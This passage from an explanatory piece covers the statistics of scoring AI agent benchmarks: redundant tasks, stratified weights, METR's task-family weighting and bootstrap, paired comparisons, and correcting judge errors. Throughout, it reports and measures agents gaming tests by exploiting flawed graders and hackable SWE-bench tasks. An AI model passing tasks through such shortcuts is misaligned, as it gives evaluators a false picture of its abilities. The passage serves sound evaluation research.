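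This problem also occurs, in a milder form, when there are only a few groups. Django supplies nearly half of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, so error bars clustered by project would depend heavily on how the agent did on Django.

### Duplicates in software testing

Software testers have long had trouble with scores that count duplicates. In mutation testing, they make many copies of a program, each with a small change such as "less than" replaced by "greater than", and run the program's tests on each copy, or mutant. The mutation score is the share of mutants that the tests catch. Many mutants are redundant because any test that catches a particular other mutant also catches them.

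Suppose a program has 100 mutants, and any test that catches one particular mutant also catches 80 others. One set of tests catches those 81 mutants and 4 of the remaining 19, for a score of 85%. Another catches the same 81 and 14 of the rest, for 95%. If the 81 count as one mutant, the scores are 5 out of 20 (25%) and 15 out of 20 (75%). Counting them separately raises both scores and narrows the gap between them from 50 percentage points to 10.

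Papadakis, Henard and colleagues (2016) showed in *Threats to the Validity of Mutation-Based Test Assessment* that redundant mutants can also change a study's conclusions. They estimated that experiments that ignored redundant mutants would wrongly find a difference between testing methods about 62% of the time. Of the recent papers they examined that used mutation scores, 68% were vulnerable to this problem.

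Testers can drop the redundant mutants, but benchmark builders shouldn't drop tasks merely because one shortcut passes them all, since those tasks are redundant only for an agent that takes the shortcut.

### Scoring groups separately

An evaluator can limit the influence of a large group of tasks by stratifying the score. The evaluator divides the tasks into groups, called strata, and gives each a weight before any agent runs, then scores each group and combines the scores using those weights.

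In this invented benchmark, 24 of the agent's passes on web-framework bugs come from a flaw in that group's test program:

| Group | Tasks | Passes | Passes without the flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web-framework bugs | 60 | 54 | 30 |
| Command-line tasks | 20 | 8 | 8 |
| Data analysis | 20 | 6 | 6 |
| **Score with equal weight per task** | | **68%** | **44%** |
| **Score with equal weight per group** | | **53%** | **40%** |

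The flaw adds 24 points to the score when every task counts equally and 13 when every group counts equally. A reviewer can also use the separate group scores (90%, 40% and 30%) to decide where to look first. But equal group weights would inflate the score more than equal task weights if the flaw were in a small group. Ten unearned passes in data analysis would add 10 points to the ordinary score and almost 17 to the stratified one.

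Equal weights also give more influence to the small groups, whose scores are less certain. The variance of the combined score is the sum of each group's variance multiplied by the square of its weight. If the tasks within each group are independent, the standard error in this example is 3.8 points when the weights match the group sizes and 5.2 points when the weights are equal. Evaluators should choose weights that reflect the work they want to measure and publish them beforehand, so that nobody can pick weights that favor a particular agent.

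Whether to stratify or cluster depends on what the score is meant to describe. A company that only cares about these three kinds of work can treat them as fixed strata. If the groups are 20 projects that represent Python software in general, another benchmark could have used 20 others, so the error bars should account for that by clustering by project.

### METR's task families

METR's time-horizon estimates use both task weights and resampling by group. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes a suite of about 230 tasks in about 80 families of 1 to 20 somewhat similar tasks. When METR fits the curve that relates success to task length, it weights each task by 1/√*m*, where *m* is the number of tasks in its family.

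Each task in a family of 16 therefore has a weight of 1/4, and the whole family has a weight of 4. A family with one task has a weight of 1, and 16 unrelated tasks have a total weight of 16. A shortcut that passes the whole family of 16 thus affects the result less than it would if every task had equal weight.

METR calculates the confidence interval with a hierarchical bootstrap, which imitates drawing a new set of tasks many times:

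1. It draws families at random from the existing ones, so some appear more than once and others not at all.
2. Within each chosen family, it draws tasks in the same way, and then attempts at each task.
3. It recalculates the weights, fits the curve again and records the time horizon.

The interval is the spread of the estimates across draws. If many of a model's passes on long tasks come from one task family, the estimate will fall whenever a draw leaves that family out, which widens the interval. METR considers the choice of tasks its main source of uncertainty, often a factor of two in either direction.

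Claude Opus 4.6's estimated time horizon fell from almost 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes when METR left out the public tasks, about 15% of the suite. High scores on RE-Bench, which contributes only five tasks to the suite, explained nearly all of the change. METR thinks those scores were legitimate, so a few related passes can change an estimate substantially even without a shortcut.

METR also leaves out whole task families when it tests how well its curve predicts new results. If it left out single tasks, the curve could still be fitted to very similar tasks from the same family, and its predictions would look more accurate than they are.

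METR removes or rescores suspected cheating before it applies the weighting and the bootstrap. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that when METR enlarged the suite from 170 to 228 tasks in January 2026, it also changed or removed some tasks that were easy to reward-hack. Neither the weighting nor the bootstrap could have corrected for those tasks.

The family weights date from March 2026. In September, METR still listed version 1.1 as current. The November update by Kinniment and colleagues includes an appendix on another statistical model, MCI. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks. The March weights may not apply to the newest estimates.

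### When two scores come from the same tasks

METR's intervals describe how much an estimate might change with a new set of tasks. They are too wide for comparing two sets of results on the same tasks. For example, when METR moved to new evaluation software, o3's time horizon on the old tasks was 94 minutes with the old software and 78 with the new. The intervals, 49 to 171 minutes and 39 to 150, mostly overlap, but METR found a statistically significant difference in favor of the old software when it compared o3's results task by task.

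Miller recommends the same approach for comparing models. The evaluator subtracts one model's result from the other's on each task, then calculates the standard error of these differences, with clustering if the tasks come in groups. If both scores have a standard error of 5.4 points and their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the standard error of the difference is also 5.4 points. Treating the two scores as uncorrelated would give 7.6 points.

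If both agents use a shortcut on the same tasks, those passes cancel out in the difference between their scores. A shortcut that only one agent uses biases the comparison by its full effect on that agent's score, and the smaller standard error can make a false lead look more convincing.

### Groups that the agent chooses

Strata have to be based on things the tested agent can't influence, such as the project, the grader or a difficulty rating assigned before the run. Dropping the tasks on which an agent took a shortcut breaks this rule. So does scoring only the tasks on which it didn't search the web, because if an agent searches whenever it is stuck, this would exclude mostly hard tasks.

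Clusters can go wrong in the same way if an evaluator chooses their members by result. In the 100-task example, grouping the 24 passes from the flaw in result collection would produce a cluster that contains only passes. A proper cluster would include every task where the agent could have used the flaw, whether or not it did.

Evaluators can stratify tasks by hackability if a separate attacker determines which tasks are hackable, because the tested agent then has no influence on the grouping.

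### Do agents pass hackable tasks more often?

Rajan compared how often 134 public submissions passed tasks with and without a known exploit, using the 49 SWE-bench Verified tasks from the hackability audit. In one run, Claude Sonnet 5.5 had found exploits on 28 of these tasks. The submissions passed those 28 tasks 63.5% of the time on average, compared with 25.7% for the other 21.

Because hackable tasks might be easier, Rajan compared them with other tasks that had the same human difficulty rating, then combined the results across ratings. The gap was still 28.6 points, and 130 of the 134 submissions did better on the hackable tasks.

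All the submissions took the same 49 tasks, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. If a few of the hackable tasks happen to be easy for language models, nearly every submission will show a gap. Rajan therefore tested the result by resampling tasks instead of counting submissions. Of 2,000 random sets of tasks with the same mix of difficulty ratings as the hackable set, at most one had a gap as large.

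The interpretation changed when all 32 tasks that Sonnet 5.5 had passed were marked, whether or not they were hackable, and the gap was nearly the same, at 27.1 points. When the random sets also had to match the hackable set in the number of tasks Sonnet 5.5 had passed, 9% of them had a gap at least as large as the real one.

| Tasks marked as hackable | Gap in points | Submissions with a positive gap | Random sets with as large a gap, same difficulty | Same difficulty and passability |
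|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4, before checking against the reference solution (14) | 14.1 | 123 of 134 | 8% | Not reported |
| Sonnet 4, after checking (11) | 7.6 | 109 of 134 | 25% | 50% |
| Sonnet 5.5, one run (28) | 28.6 | 130 of 134 | Under 0.1% | 9% |
| Sonnet 5.5, at least two of three runs (29) | 30.9 | 129 of 134 | 0.3% | 1.4% |

The first row shows how misleading it can be to treat related results as independent. If the 134 submissions were independent and equally likely to do better on either kind of task, the chance of 123 or more agreeing would be far below one in a trillion. But random sets of tasks produced a gap that large 8% of the time. Removing the three tasks that Sonnet 4 had passed only by writing the real fix cut the gap roughly in half.

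Most of the 28.6-point gap therefore seems to reflect which tasks a model can pass at all. Rajan gives the last comparison as the share of random sets, not as a remaining gap in points, so it doesn't show how much weak tests add to scores. The pooled runs suggest they add something, an effect Rajan calls "real but modest". But even this evidence is thin, because Sonnet 5.5 passed 39 tasks across the three runs and found 35 of them hackable, leaving only four passable tasks without a known exploit for comparison.

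The tasks also come from just two projects, and the comparison doesn't show how the submissions passed. A task with a small, simple fix may be easier both to solve and to cheat on.

### Correcting for a judge's mistakes

These methods assume each pass is labeled correctly, but judges sometimes confuse earned and unearned passes. An evaluator who knows how often a judge errs can correct the total with a formula from medical screening. Rogan and Gladen published it in *Estimating Prevalence from the Results of a Screening Test* (1978) to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test.

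Let *π* be the true share of passes that are unearned, *c* the share of unearned passes the judge catches, and *a* the share of earned passes it wrongly flags. The judge flags a total share *f*, made up of correct flags and false alarms:

*f* = *cπ* + *a*(1 − *π*)

Solving for *π* gives

*π* = (*f* − *a*)/(*c* − *a*)

The judge in the earlier example caught 90% of unearned passes and wrongly flagged 5% of earned ones. It flagged 92.5 of every 1,000 passes on average, so the estimated share of unearned passes is (0.0925 − 0.05)/(0.90 − 0.05), or 5%, which is the true share in that example. If the 1,000 passes came from 2,000 tasks, the raw score of 50% becomes an audited score of 47.5%. Removing every flagged pass would instead give 45.4%.

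The correction magnifies chance errors in the share of flags because it divides them by *c* − *a*. For this judge, they grow by only 18%. Some judges on ImpossibleBench caught just 42% of the shortcuts in SWE-bench tasks. If such a judge had the same 5% false alarm rate, the correction would make chance errors 2.7 times as large. If a judge flags earned and unearned passes equally often, *c* − *a* is zero and no correction is possible.

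Errors in *a* matter even more when shortcuts are rare. Suppose people label 100 earned passes and find that the judge wrongly flagged five. The 95% interval for its false-alarm rate runs from about 2% to 11%. The corrected share of unearned passes is 8% at the low end of that interval, but at the high end the formula gives a negative number, so false alarms alone could explain all the flags.

A judge's error rates can also differ between projects, so an evaluator with enough labeled passes should apply the correction within each stratum and then combine the results. The labeled passes can be related too. If all five false alarms came from one harmless habit that the judge wrongly flagged in a single project, they are closer to one mistake than to five, and the true interval is even wider.
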